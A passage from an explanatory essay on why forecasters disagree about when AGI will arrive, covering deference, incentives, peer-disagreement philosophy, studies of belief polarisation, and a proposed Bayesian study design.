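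Private evidence can't fully explain the disagreement, because people inside the same company often disagree. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median forecast for full automation is still 2040. Releasing the redacted material would help most in judging how fast AI research is going now, and much less in judging whether the acceleration will last.

### Deference, social circles and incentives

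Nobody can check every argument about AI, so forecasters rely on people they trust. This is reasonable, but it can make them count the same evidence more than once. Suppose you treat each of ten forecasters with short timelines as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they multiply your odds of short timelines by about 58. If all ten rely on the same two analyses, the right factor is closer to 2.25. Treating ten sceptics as independent when they have all read the same essay on electrification is the same mistake.

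In FRI's study, the most informative question for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, but the study couldn't show how much of this reflected deference to those people.

People have incentives to favour both short and long timelines. AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect AGI soon, and people who work on AI safety may like to think that their work is urgent. Academics with an alternative to language models gain standing if language models stall, and a commentator known for scepticism has an audience that expects more of it. The prospect of AGI arriving soon is also frightening, which gives anyone a motive to dismiss it. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the companies' enormous investments as independent support for their forecasts, since the same firms often make both, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling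 behind.

Accusations of bad motives are common, but they are poor evidence. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks some people who warn about AI want regulation to protect them from competitors. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace enthusiasm for AI to a political ideology. Both accounts offer reasons an opponent might be biased, but neither tests whether the opponent's forecasts are biased. Some forecasters have also revised their timelines in ways that count against the crudest accusations. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back, even though this made its best-known scenario look premature. Erdil has shortened his timeline by more than 20 years, despite having publicly argued for long timelines.

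### Should the two sides move towards each other?

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen takes the conciliatory view that both should become much less confident, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Thomas Kelly has defended the steadfast view that a person who reasoned correctly may keep their conclusion, because the disagreement doesn't change what the original evidence supports.

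Conciliation applies to epistemic peers, people you would expect to be right as often as you are. Adam Elga, who defends giving peers equal weight, points out that in messy disputes the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer. The dispute over AGI timelines is like this. If Erdil and another forecaster disagree about transfer learning, research bottlenecks and evolution, each has three reasons to discount the other's date for AGI.

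Track records are a fairer way to decide who counts as a peer, because they don't depend on who is right about AGI. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, but the camps have done about equally well on short-range questions. That seems a good reason for each side to move somewhat towards the other, though not necessarily to the midpoint.

Meeting the other side halfway also gives different results depending on how the forecasts are combined. Halfway between 50% and 1% is 25.5% if you average the probabilities, but 9% if you take the geometric mean of the odds. Giving equal weight to the full distributions of the two forecasters with medians of 2031 and 2043 produces a median of late 2034, well before the midpoint of their dates. The combined distribution is also broad, as Ord recommends.

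If forecasters published only the compromise, though, readers couldn't see the independent opinions behind it. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing two forecasts, one made before they considered other people's views and one made after.

### Does hearing the other side harden views?

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it didn't. Both groups found the study that supported their own side more convincing, and both said their views had become more extreme. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which conservatives who read a correction of the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it.

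Later experiments mostly failed to find that opposing evidence strengthens people's original views. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no such effect. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign of it in three large experiments, including one on the death penalty. People can still judge studies more favorably when they agree with the findings, which would slow convergence but not reverse it.

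The little evidence about AI suggests the same. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. People's starting estimates didn't significantly predict whose estimates would change, whereas they should have if sceptical listeners had resisted his argument.

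Familiarity with the subject mattered more. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The event had no control group, the audience chose to come, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the pattern suggests that debates between professional forecasters change so little because the participants have usually heard the arguments already.

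### How a study could separate the explanations

Researchers could recruit forecasters from both camps shortly before METR or Epoch AI releases a major result. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of AGI by some date, and how likely various results would be if AGI arrived by that date and if it didn't. After the release, they would estimate the probability of AGI again, and the researchers could compare this new estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives from the forecaster's earlier estimates.

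Suppose two forecasters see the same result. The first starts with a 50% probability that AGI is near and thinks the result is four times as likely if it is near as if it isn't. The second starts at 10% and thinks the result is only 1.2 times as likely. They end up at 80% and 12%, a gap of 68 points. If the second forecaster adopted the first's likelihood ratio, the gap would be 49 points. If the second adopted the first's prior instead, it would be 25. In this case, most of the disagreement comes from what they believed beforehand.

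Random assignment would help with the other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence from AI forecasters so far | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Good | Swap the two people's priors in the calculation |
| Different likelihoods | Good | Swap their likelihood ratios |
| Different reference classes | Suggestive | Give random groups different historical cases to study first |
| Late or ambiguous cruxes | Good for AI risk, less direct for timelines | Ask both camps to judge whether the same result meets a written standard |
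| Private evidence | Plausible, but insiders disagree too | Let a random half read confidential results |
| Deference | Plausible | Show a random half what their own camp forecasts |
| Motivated reasoning | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Check whether people depart from Bayes' rule in the direction that suits them |

A forecaster's prior in such a study would already include years of earlier evidence, so a large difference in priors could partly reflect differences in the likelihoods forecasters had assigned to that evidence. Repeating the study with the same people for several years would show how much of each new prior came from how they had interpreted earlier results.
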